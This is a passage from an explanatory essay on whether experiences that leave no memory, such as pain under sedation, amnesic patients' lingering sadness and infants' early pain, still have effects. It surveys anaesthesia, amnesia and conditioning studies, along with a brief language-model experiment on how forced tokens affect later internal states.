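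Once the pain is in the focus, it can affect what the patient says, whether she pulls her arm away, and whether she lets the doctor try again. If the nurse then asks for her name and a monitor starts beeping, these may displace the pain, because the focus has only a few places. Normally she would remember the pain later, because in this model items that share the focus combine into a new episode in memory. If a drug stops her brain from keeping that episode, the pain can affect things only while it stays in working memory, apart from any non-episodic learning.

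People who have taken no drug can also use information and then be unable to report it. In experiments on "attribute amnesia", a participant might see a colour word followed by a patch of colour on every trial, and judge whether the word describes the patch. When the experimenter unexpectedly asks what colour the last patch was, the participant can't say. Cowan and colleagues offer two explanations. Practice may have made the judgement automatic, so that the colour never reached the focus of attention, or the colour may have stayed there too briefly to leave a memory. If the second explanation is right, participants consciously experience the colour and use it, then immediately forget it.

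### How one judgement changes the next

An experience can also affect what the same brain does a moment later without anyone speaking or moving. Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, gives a formal version of this. A discrimination is any point at which a process settles on one of several alternatives, such as judging a touch painful or harmless. Khadangi writes

*D*ₜ → *S*ᵤ → *D*ᵥ, with *t* < *u* < *v*

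where *D*ₜ is a discrimination, *S*ᵤ is a state that it alters, and *D*ᵥ is a later discrimination that depends on that state. The altered state can be as brief as a passing change in neural activity. Much later it may be back where it started, so the path doesn't require long-term learning.

Suppose a doctor pulls a patient's arm twice, five seconds apart, and the patient normally judges a pull painful if its strength is at least 5. Judging the first pull painful lowers this threshold to 3 for the next ten seconds. The second pull has a strength of 4, so she will judge it painful only if she judged the first one painful. A minute later, her threshold is back at 5 either way. If she neither groaned nor spoke, and nothing else in her changed, the first judgement had an effect that has now disappeared.

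If both pulls are part of one episode of pain, this effect occurs within the episode, and the episode could still be in the bottom row of the table of switches.

Khadangi tested the general pattern on eight language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Khadangi forced each model to continue with one or the other of its two most likely tokens, then measured how far its internal states diverged. On the main measure, the divergence fell from between 0.81 and 0.93 after one token to between 0.24 and 0.30 after eight. However, the forced token remained in the text that the model went on processing, so the effect occurred while a record of the token was still present. Khadangi says the experiments provide no evidence that the models are conscious. A path from one discrimination to the next is only one of the theory's four conditions, and many unconscious processes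 presumably meet it.

### Working memory and consciousness

In the 2026 Scientific American article *How working memory could give rise to consciousness*, the philosopher Henry Taylor starts with people who walk into a room to fetch their keys and forget why they came. When the keys drop out of working memory, they seem to drop out of consciousness too. Taylor favours global workspace theory. In the version he describes, attention boosts some of the contents of working memory, and the brain makes those contents widely available, which makes them conscious. The same process that makes the patient's pain conscious would then also make it available for speech and movement.

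To support the role of attention, Taylor cites a study of people crossing a courtyard where a clown was riding a unicycle. Of those talking on their phones, 75% didn't report seeing the clown. But the researchers had to ask afterwards, so some people could have seen the clown and forgotten it at once. Results like this can't easily distinguish an experience that never happened from one that was forgotten by the time people were asked.

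Working memory seems too small to hold everything people are conscious of, which casts doubt on the link. In a 1997 experiment, people saw a set of coloured shapes and, about a second later, another set in which one colour might have changed. They were almost perfect at spotting changes with up to three shapes and got steadily worse with more. Yet someone looking at a hillside seems to be conscious of grass, cows, birdsong and wind all at once. Some philosophers and scientists conclude that consciousness overflows working memory, as Block does from Sperling's letters. Defenders of the link reply that people are conscious of only a few scraps at a time, and think they are conscious of more because anything they attend to becomes conscious.

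This matters for experiences without effects. Suppose the blanket presses on the patient's foot while her shoulder hurts. If consciousness overflows working memory, she may feel the pressure even though nothing makes use of it, and that feeling would be a much better candidate for the bottom row than the pain. If the defenders are right, she doesn't feel the pressure until she attends to it.

The other doubt is that working memory may hold things that people aren't conscious of. In a 2011 experiment, a striped patch appeared for about 17 milliseconds, too briefly for participants to see it consciously. They then saw another patch for longer and judged whether it was tilted to the left or right of the first. They did better than chance, and the experimenters concluded that participants had held the first patch's angle in working memory without being aware of it.

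Taylor replies that information can be partly in working memory, and that the unseen patch falls in this grey area. He adds that some philosophers think there may be a similar grey area between conscious and unconscious. This could save the link between working memory and consciousness, but it makes that link harder to test. It makes little difference to the argument about causes, because a state that is only partly in working memory still has an effect if it changes somebody's answer.

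### Drugs that spare conversation

Midazolam makes neurons less excitable by acting on GABA-A receptors, through which the brain inhibits its own activity. *Neuropsychopharmacological effects of midazolam on the human brain* describes the drug as causing strong anterograde amnesia, or trouble retaining what happens after receiving it. At higher doses it also makes patients drowsy, and drowsy people take in less, which might be the only reason they forget.

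Drowsiness doesn't fully explain the memory loss that some sedative drugs cause. Etomidate, an anaesthetic that acts on GABA-A receptors, weakens long-term potentiation in the hippocampus. Researchers think this lasting strengthening of connections between neurons underlies memory. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* reports that etomidate sedated mice lacking the α5 subunit, a component of some GABA-A receptors, as much as other mice but did not impair their memory. *Drug induced Amnesia Is a Separate Phenomenon* also distinguished memory impairment from sedation in 65 human volunteers, who received midazolam, propofol, other drugs or a placebo and pressed a button when they heard a target tone.

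Veselis, Reinsel and colleagues (2004), in *Information Loss over Time Defines the Memory Defect of Propofol*, tested how well people recognised words both during sedation and afterwards. They randomly assigned 83 healthy volunteers to propofol, one of two other sedatives, or a placebo. During the infusion, each volunteer heard a word every three seconds for 11 minutes and pressed one of two buttons to show whether it had come up before. Some words were repeated after 6 seconds, when working memory was enough to recognise them, and others after 33 seconds, when it was not. The volunteers took another recognition test at 225 minutes, once the drugs had worn off.

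Because people reacted so differently to the same dose, Veselis and colleagues divided each drug group in half by how well its members had recognised words after 33 seconds. The better half were only lightly sedated. They responded to 87% of the words and, at every delay, got as many right as people on the placebo. But by the final test, those in this half who were on propofol had lost 39% of the material, compared with 17 to 23% for those on the other drugs. Memory for words heard before the infusion was unaffected.

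So a person on a low dose of propofol can listen, decide and respond about as well as anyone else, yet forget far more of what they heard by the end of the day. The comparison is limited, though, because dividing people by their performance partly loses the protection of random assignment, and the better half of the propofol group had at most about 13 people. The participants were also hearing words, and the result may not apply to pain.

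The 33-second result also complicates the idea that these drugs prevent storage. A word that someone can recognise after ten other words is already in long-term memory. By the definitions used here, the brain stored that word and then lost it. The setting of the record switch in the three-switch model therefore has to be given for a particular time. If the patient's pain was stored and lost in the same way, it could have led her to refuse another attempt half a minute later, even though she recalled nothing after ten minutes.

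Some memories that seem lost may only be hard to retrieve. *EEG and memory effects of low dose infusions of propofol* reports that nine of ten people recalled less than half of the complex scenes they saw during an infusion. They needed stronger cues than usual, and their average retrieval time rose from about a minute and a half to seven minutes. Some trace of the scenes must have remained for the cues to work.

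Propofol can even weaken the memory of something that ended before the drug was given. In *Propofol Modulates Early Memory Consolidation in Humans*, people who had a general anaesthetic shortly after learning something remembered it less well, and the effect seemed limited to a brief period after learning. The drug can't have dulled their experience of learning, which was already over, so their poorer memory came from what happened to the trace afterwards.

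Propofol often stings as it enters the vein. *Incidence and predictors of postoperative recall of propofol injection pain* found that many patients reacted visibly, but only about 10% recalled the pain the next day, typically rating it 7 out of 10. Visible reactions did not reliably predict who would recall it. We would expect this if separate mechanisms control whether we can use an experience immediately and whether we record it in episodic memory. However, some of the reactions may have been reflexes, and the study was a small pilot.

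### Leaving one hand free to answer

Surgeons often need a patient's muscles to be completely relaxed, so the anaesthetist gives a paralysing drug along with the anaesthetic. A paralysed patient who is awake can't say so. *General Anesthesia* points out that asking her afterwards misses everything she doesn't remember.

The isolated forearm technique, introduced by the anaesthetist Michael Tunstall in the 1970s, keeps one of a patient's hands able to move after she has been given a paralysing drug. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* (Pandit, 2025) describes the procedure. Once the patient is under, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one arm to cut off its blood supply, then gives the paralysing drug through the other arm. The drug doesn't reach the muscles below the cuff, so the patient can still move that hand. Someone then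 asks her to squeeze.

In *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation*, Sanders, Gaskell and colleagues (2017) tested patients in routine practice for "connected consciousness", which means experience of one's surroundings, as opposed to dreaming. They did this shortly after the anaesthetist had put a breathing tube into the patient's windpipe. Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues did a larger study of younger adults in 2023. Some details below come from the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022).

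| | Sanders and colleagues | Lennertz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 260 adults at six sites | 338 people aged 18 to 40 at ten hospitals |
| Squeezed on command | 12 (4.6%) | 37 (11%) |
| Signalled pain | 5 of the 12 | About half of the 37 |
| Remembered afterwards | None of the 253 questioned recalled anything from the operation | Nobody remembered the commands; one person clearly recalled the surgery |

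Of all the patients tested, about 2% in the earlier study and about 5% in the later one signalled pain. In the later study, 13% of women responded, compared with 6% of men. Patients who received anaesthetic continuously until the tube went in were less likely to respond, which suggests that the first dose was wearing off in some of the others.

Other studies have found much higher rates. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which 393 of 1,131 patients, or 35%, responded at some point. But according to *Making brain monitoring routine*, many forearm studies deliberately used low doses of anaesthetic, so we can't infer from that figure how often patients respond in ordinary operations. Sanders and colleagues consider their own 4.6% a conservative estimate.

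### What a squeeze shows

A hand might close by chance, or because any voice startles the patient. Lennertz and colleagues checked this by also saying something meaningless. Thirteen people moved after the command but not after the nonsense, and four did the opposite. If the words made no difference, each of these 17 people would have been equally likely to fall in either group. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4, in either direction, would then be

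2 × [C(17,13) + C(17,14) + C(17,15) + C(17,16) + C(17,17)] / 2¹⁷ ≈ 0.049

or about one in twenty. So the meaning of the words probably mattered, but four people moving only after nonsense shows that some squeezes are not answers to anything.

*Making brain monitoring routine* distinguishes a squeeze on command, which needs some functioning cortex, from a movement when the surgeon cuts, which is largely a spinal reflex. To follow an instruction such as "squeeze my hand twice if you are experiencing pain", a patient has to understand the condition, keep it in mind, compare it with her present state and count to two. This seems to use working memory, with the pain as one of its inputs. In the earlier study, seven of the 12 responders did not give the pain signal, so the responders weren't all squeezing twice regardless of what they felt.

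A better test would ask half of the patients to squeeze twice if they are in pain and the other half to squeeze twice if they are not. Patients who merely tended to repeat the movement would then seem to be in pain under one instruction and comfortable under the other. This would be like the nurse asking about the patient's other shoulder.

Even a reliable signal wouldn't settle whether the patient felt anything. The 2011 experiment suggests that people can use information they aren't conscious of. Anaesthetists generally tell patients beforehand that they will hear commands, so squeezing might become partly automatic, like the practised colour judgements. But the unseen patch nudged people's guesses, and the colour judgements came after many repetitions, while a patient who answers a question about her own pain is doing something harder, usually for the first time. *Are we really unconscious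 in "unconscious" states?* interprets such responses as suggesting enough consciousness for some voluntary action, which seems the more natural reading.

Pandit, more cautiously, declines to infer either will or consciousness from the movements, and points to a strange pattern in them. Patients with one free hand will squeeze when asked, but they rarely move it to attract attention, even during surgery. Lightly anaesthetised patients who have had no paralysing drug, by contrast, often jerk or grimace when the surgeon cuts, but in two studies with 300 such patients, nobody moved on command.

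He proposes that paralysis itself makes patients more alert. When lower parts of the brain start a movement, they send the cortex a copy of the instruction, and the cortex compares it with what the body then does. If a painful stimulus sets off a movement and most of the muscles don't respond, the mismatch rouses the cortex. If he is right, the technique helps create the state it detects, and its numbers may not apply to patients whose muscles work normally. This is still a hypothesis, and it relies on comparing patients from different studies, who may not have been anaesthetised equally deeply.

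It is also odd that patients who signal pain when asked don't wave their free hand to complain of it. The pain may be mild or may not trouble them, or it may be severe but the drugs have removed their ability to start an action on their own. The squeeze carries too little information to show which of these is true.

The absence of a squeeze is ambiguous too, because a patient who is dreaming vividly is having experiences but may not hear the request. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* separates being conscious from being connected to one's surroundings and from responding. Pandit argues that a patient who doesn't move either spontaneously or after repeated commands is certainly well enough anaesthetised. That may be so for an anaesthetist's purposes, but the patient could still be conscious.

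### Records outside the patient

When a patient in a forearm study squeezes, the anaesthetist raises the dose. No hospital uses the forearm technique routinely, but anaesthetists respond similarly to a groan, a grimace or a jerk. British guidance says to deepen the anaesthetic or give more pain relief first, rather than just giving more of the paralysing drug. A few seconds of forgotten pain can therefore change how much drug is in the patient's blood and how soon she wakes up, as well as what goes into her notes.

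These are effects of the pain only if the pain, rather than a reflex, caused her grimace, so the case is stronger when she has answered a question about the pain.

The studies themselves are records of this kind. In the study by Sanders and colleagues, five people squeezed twice to report pain, and there is no sign that any of them remembered it. If one of them had felt no pain and squeezed only once, the published figure would probably be four. The 12 responders averaged 39 years old, compared with 51 for the other patients. Lennertz and colleagues then studied young adults, noting that such responses might be more common among them. The squeezes of a few people who recalled nothing may therefore have influenced which patients other researchers tested years later.

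Raising the dose can also affect the patient's memory. Suppose she groans because the pull hurts, and the doctor gives her more propofol within a minute. Her brain has only begun to consolidate the memory of the pull, and the extra drug may prevent it from finishing. If so, the pain helped cause her amnesia, because if the pull had hurt less, she would have stayed quiet, received no more propofol, and perhaps remembered it.

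## Lasting effects of experiences that no one remembers

The sedated patient's pain may also have changed her in ways that outlast the drug, such as making her stiffen when someone takes her arm. People with amnesia, young children and surgical patients all show changes of roughly this kind. It is harder to tell whether the change was caused by an experience or by unconscious processing of the same event.

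### A pin in the handshake

In 1911 the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède described hiding a pin in his hand and pricking a woman with severe amnesia as they shook hands. She forgot the prick, but when he later offered his hand again, she refused to shake it. According to *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of research on learning without awareness, she explained that people sometimes hide pins in their hands, as if this were well known.

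Later writers differ on how long the effect lasted. *The Remains of the Day in Dissociative Amnesia* puts her refusal on the next day, while *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* puts it only "some time later". Either way, this is an anecdote about a single incident with one patient, so we can't tell from it whether she would have refused anybody's hand that day.

Her explanation is also odd if she had learned only to fear the handshake, because a conditioned fear could make her pull away but wouldn't tell her about pins. Perhaps she remembered a fact but forgot where she had learned it, like the visitor to Caracas who forgets the café. Or perhaps a fragment of the event came to mind and she didn't recognise it as a memory. *Unconscious knowledge* warns that researchers can easily confuse this sort of involuntary explicit memory with implicit memory. If a fragment did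 come to mind, her brain had stored part of the episode.

Bechara, Tranel and colleagues, in *Double dissociation of conditioning and declarative knowledge* (1995), separated the fear from the facts more cleanly. They showed people colours and played them tones, some of which came just before a startlingly loud horn. After enough pairings, most people's palms begin to sweat at the warning signal alone. Bechara and colleagues measured this response and also asked which signals had come before the horn. They tested three patients with damage on both sides of the brain:

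| Damage | Sweated at the warning signal | Knew which signals came before the horn |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | Yes | No |
| Amygdala | No | Yes |
| Both | No | No |

The patient with amygdala damage showed the opposite pattern from the patient with hippocampal damage, which rules out the explanation that facts are simply harder to learn than fear. There was only one patient of each kind, but the result fits a good deal of research on animals. *The Temporal Dynamics Model* proposes that the two structures begin changing independently when a stressful event begins, so each could store its own part of the record. A drug that stopped the sedated patient's hippocampus from storing the pull might therefore leave her amygdala able to learn from it.

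### Sadness that outlasts the film

In *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*, Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010) asked whether a feeling can outlast the memory of what caused it. They studied five patients with severe damage to the hippocampus on both sides. The patients watched sad film clips, including a funeral from *Steel Magnolias*, on one day and comic clips on another. Each time, the patients took a memory test five to ten minutes after the clips ended, and rated their feelings before the clips and several times over about the next half hour.

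The five healthy people in the comparison group remembered six to eight times as many details as the patients, some of whom remembered none. Yet all five patients stayed sad after the sad films and happy after the comic ones. National Geographic's *Amnesiacs show that emotions linger long after memories fade* describes a woman who cried for several minutes during the sad films. When tested, she couldn't remember any details of them, but she stayed sad for well over half an hour.

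The patients' sadness also lasted longer than the healthy group's. Feinstein suggested that people who don't know why they are sad can't deal with the feeling. One patient similarly said that when she felt really sad, she had to find out why. Merel Kindt, who studies fear memories, pointed out that the experimenters could have tested Feinstein's suggestion by telling the patients about the films and seeing whether their sadness faded, but they didn't do this.

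In *Feelings without memory in Alzheimer disease* (2014), Guzmán-Vélez, Feinstein and Tranel repeated the experiment with 17 patients who had Alzheimer's disease and 17 healthy people of similar age. According to Neuroscience News' *Alzheimer’s Patients Can Still Feel the Emotion*, participants watched about 20 minutes of sad films and later 20 minutes of happy ones, and took a memory test about five minutes after each. Four patients recalled no facts about the films, and one didn't remember watching any. All four who recalled nothing about the sad films were still sad after the memory test, and three were still sad at 30 minutes.

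The figures Neuroskeptic quotes in *The Memory Fades, The Emotion Remains* only weakly support a common claim in reports of this study, that the less patients remembered, the longer their sadness lasted. The correlation between memory and later sadness was −0.37, so memory accounted for about 14% of the variation in sadness (0.37² ≈ 0.14). This correlation was also calculated from patients and healthy participants together. If Alzheimer's disease both impairs memory and slows recovery from sadness, we would see such a correlation even if memory made no difference among the patients.

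*Amnesia and emotion* describes a severely amnesic man, AC, who reacted differently from Feinstein's patients. He responded normally when experimenters tried to induce most emotions, but reported clearly positive feelings when they tried to make him sad. He could also retrieve a substantial amount of information three weeks later when given cues, so the brain can store information despite severe amnesia.

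The sadness half an hour later was partly the same experience still going on, rather than an after-effect. But watching the funeral was also an experience, and it ended when the clip did. The patients forgot it, yet it (or the processing that went with it) was still affecting how they felt. This effect need not involve any learning. National Geographic suggests that the state of the patients' bodies may have kept the emotion going, in which case the trace was partly outside the brain.

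### Before the first memory

Most adults remember nothing from before the age of about three or four. Freud named this infantile amnesia and thought that people repress early memories because the memories are so emotional. Many later psychologists thought that an infant's hippocampus is too immature to form lasting records. If they were right, infancy would be full of experiences that the brain never stored as episodes.

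An event can still affect infants months later. Anna Taddio and colleagues (1997) filmed 87 baby boys at their routine vaccination at four or six months. Thirty-two were uncircumcised. The others had taken part as newborns in a randomised trial of pain relief for circumcision, in which 29 received an anaesthetic cream and 26 a placebo. When the needle went in, the share of time spent crying rose by about 54 percentage points in the placebo group and 25 in the uncircumcised group. Observers' ratings of the babies' pain rose by 5.1 and 3.1 points respectively on a ten-point scale. Boys who had received the cream fell in between.

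Parents decide whether to circumcise, so the uncircumcised boys may have differed in other ways. The comparison between cream and placebo doesn't have this weakness, and it suggests that the pain of the first procedure, or the strength of the signal reaching the spinal cord, affected the response to the second. It doesn't suggest that the babies remembered anything, because injury can make nerve cells in the spinal cord more sensitive without leaving any record of an event.

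Experiments on rodents suggest that infants store some memories that they later seem to forget. A 17-day-old mouse that receives a shock in a box will freeze in the same box the next day, but it forgets within weeks, whereas a mouse trained as an adult remembers for months. Axel Guskjolen and colleagues (2018) labelled the hippocampal cells that were active while infant mice learned this. When the mice were grown and had apparently forgotten, the researchers activated those cells with light, and the mice froze again, even three months after training. Alessio Travaglia and colleagues (2016) restored a memory in rats without stimulating the cells directly. Their infant rats learned to avoid a dark compartment where they had received a shock, then seemed to forget. The rats avoided it again after a later visit to the apparatus, followed by a reminder shock somewhere else.

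Nobody can do the light experiment on people, but Tristan Yates and colleagues (2025) scanned the brains of 26 awake infants aged four months to two years. The infants saw a series of pictures, and a little later each old picture appeared beside a new one. Infants tended to look longer at an old picture if their hippocampus had been more active when they first saw it, which suggests that they recognized it. The effect was clearest in infants over a year old.

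In *Infant memories* (The Transmitter, 2026), Paul Frankland, Sheena Josselyn and Nick Turk-Browne, who have worked on several of these experiments, present infantile amnesia as a failure of natural retrieval, not of encoding. That now seems the better view for rodents. In humans, the scans show that infants' brains can register a picture and keep it for a minute or so, but this is far from showing that a record of a second birthday survives in a forty-year-old. Even in mice, freezing when the cells are switched on doesn't prove that the animal recalls the box, because it may just become afraid.

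### Words played during surgery

In 1965 the South African psychiatrist Bernard Levinson reported a staged emergency. While each of ten dental patients was under deep anaesthesia, the anaesthetist announced that the patient's lips were too blue and that he was going to give more oxygen. None of the ten remembered this. A month later Levinson hypnotised them, and four repeated the words almost exactly, while another four became agitated. The study had no comparison group, and Levinson, who questioned the patients, knew what they had heard. Hypnotised people are also known for giving the answers a questioner wants.

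Later researchers mostly used priming, which relies less on the questioner. They played a list of words through headphones during the operation. Afterwards they gave the patient the first few letters of a word, or a related word, and asked for whatever came to mind. If patients produced words from that list more often than words from a list they hadn't heard, they had retained something of what was played.

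Studies conflict on whether patients retain anything they hear under general anaesthesia. John Kihlstrom, Daniel Schacter, Randall Cork and colleagues (1990) played pairs of related words to patients under isoflurane, an inhaled anaesthetic. The patients couldn't recall or recognise the words but were more likely to produce them in free association, an effect called priming. Two years later, much the same team found no priming in patients given sufentanil, an opioid, with nitrous oxide. Philip Merikle and Meredyth Daneman (1996) pooled 44 studies with 2,517 patients and concluded that patients do retain some information, if they are tested within about a day and a half of the operation.

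The drug, the delay and the depth of the anaesthetic probably all matter. Gitta Lubke and colleagues (1999) played words to 96 patients having emergency surgery after injuries, while a monitor estimated from their brain waves how deeply unconscious they were. The lighter the anaesthetic when a word was played, the more likely the patient was to complete its opening letters with that word later. But some effect remained at depths that anaesthetists consider adequate for surgery.

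Small effects also produce conflicting results by themselves. Suppose that patients complete 30% of word beginnings with the target word if they never heard it and 34% if they did, and that each patient gets 16 of each kind. Chance alone makes the difference in one patient's scores vary with a standard deviation of

√(0.30 × 0.70/16 + 0.34 × 0.66/16) ≈ 0.165

With 25 patients, the standard error of the average difference is 0.165/√25 = 0.033, which is nearly as big as the effect of 0.04. A study of that size would reach the usual threshold for significance only about 23% of the time, and a study with 96 patients would reach it about two times in three. Real patients and words also differ from one another, which makes the effect harder to detect. So we would expect mostly negative studies with an occasional positive one if the priming were real and slight, but we might also expect this pattern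 if there were no priming and journals preferred positive results.

Some patients can follow commands during an operation, so if the priming is real, some of the people who showed it may have been conscious when they heard the words. Their priming would then come from a forgotten experience. If the others were unconscious throughout, their priming shows that the brain can learn words without any experience of them. A test given after surgery can't distinguish the two groups.

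### Which events the brain had stored

Some of these studies concern events that the brain probably never stored, and others concern events that it stored but the person or animal couldn't retrieve.

| Who | What outlasted recall | Had the brain stored the episode? |
|---|---|---|
| Claparède's patient | Refusing a handshake | Perhaps in part, since she mentioned pins |
| Bechara's patient with hippocampal damage | Sweating at a warning signal | Probably not |
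| Feinstein's patients | Sadness or happiness for about half an hour | Probably not beyond a few minutes, apart from scraps |
| Patients with Alzheimer's disease | The same | Unclear, because the disease affects both storage and retrieval |
| Circumcised newborns | A stronger reaction to a needle months later | Probably not, though nobody has a way to check |
| Mice and rats trained in infancy | Fear or avoidance that experimenters could bring back | Yes, but they couldn't normally retrieve it |
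| Surgical patients | A tendency to produce certain words | Unclear, and some may never have experienced the words |

The rodents are the clearest case of a memory that is stored but inaccessible, and they show how easily such a memory can be mistaken for an experience that was never stored. The patients with hippocampal damage come closest to having experiences that were never stored, yet those experiences still affected them. In the three-switch model, the switch for the record was off, and either the switch for non-episodic learning was on or the effect persisted as a mood.

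### Was it the experience?

In all of these studies, something happened to a person or animal, and their behaviour later changed. The event usually triggers both an experience and much unconscious processing, and either could have caused the change. Unlike in the dispute over epiphenomenalism, the two possible causes are physical processes in different circuits, so experiments can in principle separate them.

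Let *E* be 1 if the person consciously experiences the event and 0 if not, let *V* be the strength of the unconscious processing that runs beside the experience, and let *N* be the amount learned. A simple model is

*N* = *aE* + *bV*

where *a* and *b* say how much each contributes. Claparède's patient felt the pin, so both terms were present, and her refusal tells us only that they weren't both zero. The obvious way to find *a* is to compare people who saw something with people who didn't. The difference in what they learned is

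*N*(seen) − *N*(unseen) = *a* + *b*[*V*(seen) − *V*(unseen)]

This equals *a* only if the unconscious processing was equally strong in both groups. It usually isn't, because experimenters make pictures invisible by showing them briefly or covering them with other images, which weakens unconscious processing too. People would then learn more from the pictures they saw even if consciously seeing them contributed nothing.

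The experience also seems to matter more in some studies than in others. In the circumcised newborns, the unconscious route could explain the whole effect, because anaesthetic cream blocks the nerves in the skin and so reduces both the pain and the signals to the spinal cord. A general anaesthetic can separate the two. Stephen Abram and Tony Yaksh (1993) gave rats an inhaled anaesthetic, injected an irritant into a paw, and then let them wake. The rats still showed the heightened pain behaviour that normally develops some minutes after such an injection, whereas morphine given beforehand prevented it. If the anaesthetised rats felt nothing when they were injected, their nervous systems became sensitised without an experience of pain.

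The sad films are the most persuasive case on the other side. One clip in the Alzheimer's study showed a mother having to choose between her children. To be saddened by it, a viewer has to understand who the people are and what is about to happen. Nobody has shown that a film people can't consciously see makes them cry, let alone keeps them sad for half an hour. This doesn't prove that the experience matters, since the understanding alone might produce the sadness. But an explanation that leaves out the experience has to account for much more here than in the needle case.

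### Learning from faces nobody saw

Many researchers long thought that the brain could form habits and conditioned responses unconsciously, but that the hippocampus linked separate items into new combinations only when a person was conscious of them. If so, a newly learned link between items would be good evidence of an earlier conscious experience.

In *Hippocampus Is Place of Interaction between Unconscious and Conscious Memories* (2015), Züst, Colella and colleagues tested whether people could link an unfamiliar face with an occupation without consciously seeing either. Volunteers lay in a brain scanner and watched for a horizontal or vertical line among flickering patterns. Between the patterns, the experimenters showed 16 pairs, each a man's face with the word "actor" or "politician". Each pair appeared for 17 milliseconds at a time, 12 times in six seconds.

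Afterwards they showed each face again, visibly and without the word, followed by a celebrity whom the volunteer had to classify as an actor or a politician. People answered faster when the unseen word had matched the celebrity's occupation than when the face had never been paired with a word. They were also predicted to answer more slowly when the word had been the wrong occupation, but they didn't. The hippocampus was active together with areas that store general knowledge while people were taking in the invisible pairs, and was less active when a face paired with a matching word made the later answer easier.

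The result depends on the volunteers not having consciously seen the pairs. Züst and colleagues tested 42 men and analysed 33, excluding two who didn't know the celebrities well enough and seven who did better than chance when asked to pick out hidden faces or words. The threshold was strict, but each test had only 50 trials. Someone who could pick correctly 55% of the time would score 28 or less about three times in five, and would be classed as unaware. A few of the 33 may therefore have glimpsed something.

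If we accept the finding, hippocampal involvement doesn't show that a person was conscious of what they learned. But experience may still contribute something when people are conscious. Züst and colleagues think that consciousness strengthens memories in the hippocampus. A dozen unconscious exposures produced a slight gain in speed, whereas a person who consciously sees a face with a label once can often say later what the label was. We again face the problem of *a* and *V*, which is to determine how much of that advantage comes from the experience and how much from a longer and clearer signal.

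### A gap of half a second

Robert Clark and Larry Squire (1998) studied eyeblink conditioning, one form of which seems to need a more specific sort of awareness. Volunteers heard two sounds, a tone and a burst of static, only one of which predicted a puff of air to the eye. In delay conditioning, the sound is still playing when the puff arrives, while in trace conditioning it stops half a second or a second earlier. The experimenters showed the volunteers a silent film to keep them from thinking too much about the sounds. Afterward, the volunteers answered true-or-false questions about how the sounds and the puff had been related.

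Volunteers learned delay conditioning equally well whether or not they had noticed which sound predicted the puff of air. With trace conditioning, only those who had noticed learned to blink at the right sound. Four patients with amnesia from hippocampal damage learned delay conditioning normally but didn't learn trace conditioning.

"Awareness" here means knowing that the sound predicts the puff. All the volunteers consciously heard the sounds and felt the puffs, including those who learned delay conditioning without noticing the relation, so the experiment doesn't compare experience with no experience. It also doesn't establish whether awareness or conditioning came first, because a person might notice that they blink at the sound and work out the relation from that. In a follow-up in 1999, Clark and Squire told some volunteers about the relation in advance and kept others too busy to notice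 it. Those who were too busy didn't acquire trace conditioning. This comes closer to manipulating awareness directly, although a distracting task also takes attention away from the sounds.

Trace conditioning seems to need awareness and learning to link invisible faces with words seems not to, although both involve the hippocampus. Timing may explain the difference. The faces and words appeared together, whereas in trace conditioning the brain has to keep some record of the sound until the puff arrives. Experience, or the working memory that usually goes with it, may matter for learning mainly when there is a gap between the two events. If so, the sedated patient could learn to stiffen at a hand on her arm without consciously connecting it with the pain, because the hand was still there when the pain came. Learning to dread a phrase that the doctor had spoken a second earlier might require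 experience or working memory.

### If experience is what changes the synapses

Lamme, in *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness* (2006), offers a way to avoid the choice between experience and parallel processing, at least for vision. When an image reaches the eye, signals pass up through the visual areas at about 10 milliseconds per level and reach the whole brain within 100 to 150 milliseconds, in what Lamme calls the feedforward sweep. Cells that respond to faces already do so during this sweep, but he thinks seeing starts only when higher areas send signals back to lower ones and the two keep exchanging signals, which he calls recurrent processing.

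Recurrent processing also keeps connected neurons active at the same time, which, according to the Hebb rule, strengthens the connections between them. Lamme infers that a stimulus changes the brain if it sets off recurrent processing, but has no lasting impact if it sets off only the feedforward sweep. Partly for this reason, he proposes to define consciousness as recurrent processing, and he concludes that "we need consciousness to learn."

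If he is right, the visual experience and the process that causes the learning are the same thing, so there is no separate *V* that could cause the learning instead. Very few experiences would leave no trace, because even a sight that a person never reported would have begun to alter the synapses that carried it. Lamme describes an experiment in which people concentrated on a stream of letters while squares sometimes appeared in the background. Half of them later said that they hadn't seen any squares, but recordings showed recurrent processing of the squares in their visual areas. On his view, they probably saw the squares and forgot them, and their brains may have learned something from seeing them. He predicts that experiments will show such learning follows the colour a person experiences, not the wavelength of the light.

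The inference from the Hebb rule is doubtful. Hebb proposed that a connection strengthens when one neuron repeatedly helps to make another fire, and a neuron in the feedforward sweep does this to the next neuron. Recurrent processing may well produce stronger or longer-lasting changes, but these would differ only in degree.

The invisible faces are also hard for Lamme to explain. He relies on experiments in which a second image prevents a first from becoming visible, apparently by interrupting recurrent processing. Züst and colleagues hid the faces in the same way, and their volunteers still learned. Lamme would have to say either that the feedforward sweep can leave a lasting trace, which he denies, or that some recurrent processing still occurred. If it did, his definition implies that people briefly experienced faces they couldn't pick out above chance. Delay conditioning creates a similar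 difficulty because it depends on the cerebellum, which Lamme, following Giulio Tononi, thinks lacks the sort of mutual connections that consciousness requires.

SelfAwarePatterns' *Recurrent processing theory and the function of consciousness* objects that Lamme has in effect defined consciousness as the ability to remember something, and that activity confined to visual areas includes no emotional reaction. The second objection matters more for the patient with a dislocated shoulder than for someone looking at squares, because a pain that nobody minds at all is at best an unusual sort of pain. A theory that fits unnoticed squares may therefore not fit the patient's pain.

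Sedation could test whether people always learn when they are conscious. Some sedatives reduce the strengthening of synapses at doses that leave people able to listen and reply. If recurrent processing continued in the patient's brain while she told the nurse that it hurt, and the drug kept her synapses from changing, then by Lamme's definition she had an experience and learned nothing from it. Her case would show that people can be conscious without learning, even if Lamme is right that learning requires consciousness.

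## Telling a forgotten experience from one that never happened

Nobody recorded the sedated patient's brain during the pull. If a doctor asks her the next day whether it hurt, she'll say that she remembers nothing. The less likely she would have been to remember pain, the less her answer should lower the doctor's confidence that she felt it.

### What a missing memory is worth

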